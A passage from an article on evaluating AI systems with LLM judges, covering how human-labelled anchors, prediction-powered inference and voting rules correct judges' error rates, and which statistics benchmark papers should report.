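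The team's correction estimates every model's true accuracy and every judge's two error rates at once. The usual formula uses these values to predict what share of each model's comments each judge should accept. With 14 models and 14 judges, there are 196 known shares and 42 unknowns (14 accuracies and 28 error rates). A program looks for the values that best fit the shares, with a penalty for contradicting the human labels. Without any human labels, the correction was up to 15.8 points off, because the judges were lenient in the same way and their verdicts alone did not show it.

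Using human labels for five models reduced the error for the sixth to 1.2 points. The best voting rule, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges objected, was off by up to 2.8 points, and the worst single judge was off by 17.6 points.

These figures are closer than they look. The 2.8 is the largest error over six models, while the 1.2 is an average, because calibrating on five models leaves only one to predict in each test. The task was also fairly easy, since five of the six models had accuracies between 92.8% and 95.4%. If we had ignored the judges and guessed each model's accuracy as the average of the other five, the average error would have been 2.3 points.

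The five sets of labels also contain about 5,000 comments, and the team estimates that annotating five models' feedback took 200 hours. For someone with one system to test, labelling a sample of its answers would take much less work. The method makes sense for a group that tests new models every few weeks and already has the labels. It still relies on each judge having the same error rates for every model, which was not the case on biology, so a new model with an unusual style would need some labels of its own.

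### What a benchmark should report

Few benchmarks report any of this. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers included any statistics. In proposed guidelines, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommend confidence intervals and measures against judges' errors, but Arawjo finds that such guidance often leaves the choice of method to the reader.

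Many researchers measure how well the judge agrees with people, then run ordinary significance tests on its raw scores. Arawjo's simulations show that this is unsafe even when agreement is high. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight preference for one system's style looks like a clear result. In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant difference where none existed, even though the hypothetical researchers had combined several judges and had two people check a random subset.

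Each item in the table guards against an error that has misled someone, or could have, in the cases so far.

| What to report | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| The judge's exact version and full prompt | Whether two scores are on the same scale |
| The number of anchors and how the researchers chose them | Whether the correction is precise, and whether it applies to these answers |
| Who the human raters were, what they saw and how they settled disagreements | What a "correct" or "good" answer means here |
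| False rejections and false acceptances for each system, as counts | Whether a raw score is a minimum, and whether the systems can share a correction |
| The signed gap for each system | Which way the judge errs, and whether it favours one system |
| The corrected score, the method and the interval | Whether a lead is larger than the uncertainty |

Fiedler's checklist covers most of the statistical items and includes advice to weaken claims when the judge is poor. It leaves out the judge's version and prompt, and who the human raters were. Changing the judge or the raters can move a score by more than the differences that benchmarks usually report, as happened with the upgraded essay judges and with the health coach, which users and experts rated differently.

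For the example with 2,000 answers, the statistical part of the report would fit in a few lines. The judge accepted 70.0% of the answers. On 100 anchors drawn at random from the same system's output, it rejected 10 of the 78 that people accepted and accepted 3 of the other 22, which gives a signed gap of −7 points. Prediction-powered inference gives a corrected score of 77%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 84%.

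The counts matter because percentages alone don't show how little evidence there may be. A false acceptance rate of 13.6%, when it comes from 3 out of 22, is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 33%. The correction depends entirely on 13 disagreements, which split 10 to 3, and McNemar's test gives that split a p-value of 0.09. Readers who see the counts can tell that this judge is probably harsh but that the evidence is not conclusive.

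The usual formulas assume that the anchors are a random sample. A team short of money might prefer to label the answers on which several judges disagree, since those seem the most informative. But the judge makes more mistakes on such answers, so the correction would be wrong for the rest unless the method accounts for how the team chose them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) addresses one form of non-random selection by extending the approach to rankings in which earlier votes determine which two models people compare next.

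Comparing two systems requires an interval for the difference between their scores as well as one for each score. With 100 random anchors for each of A and B and a very large number of judged answers, prediction-powered inference would on average recover A's true lead of 4 points, but with a margin of 8 points either way. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 400 anchors per system. Using the same questions for both systems may reduce this number, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Benchmark maintainers who cannot collect enough anchors can still report that the two systems are too close to separate.

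Researchers can make their human labels reusable by publishing the anchors with each system's answers and the human verdicts. When a company withdraws or upgrades the judge, anyone can then measure the new version's error rates on the same anchors without collecting more labels. In an afternoon, a reader could find a shift like the one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on the Brazilian essays.
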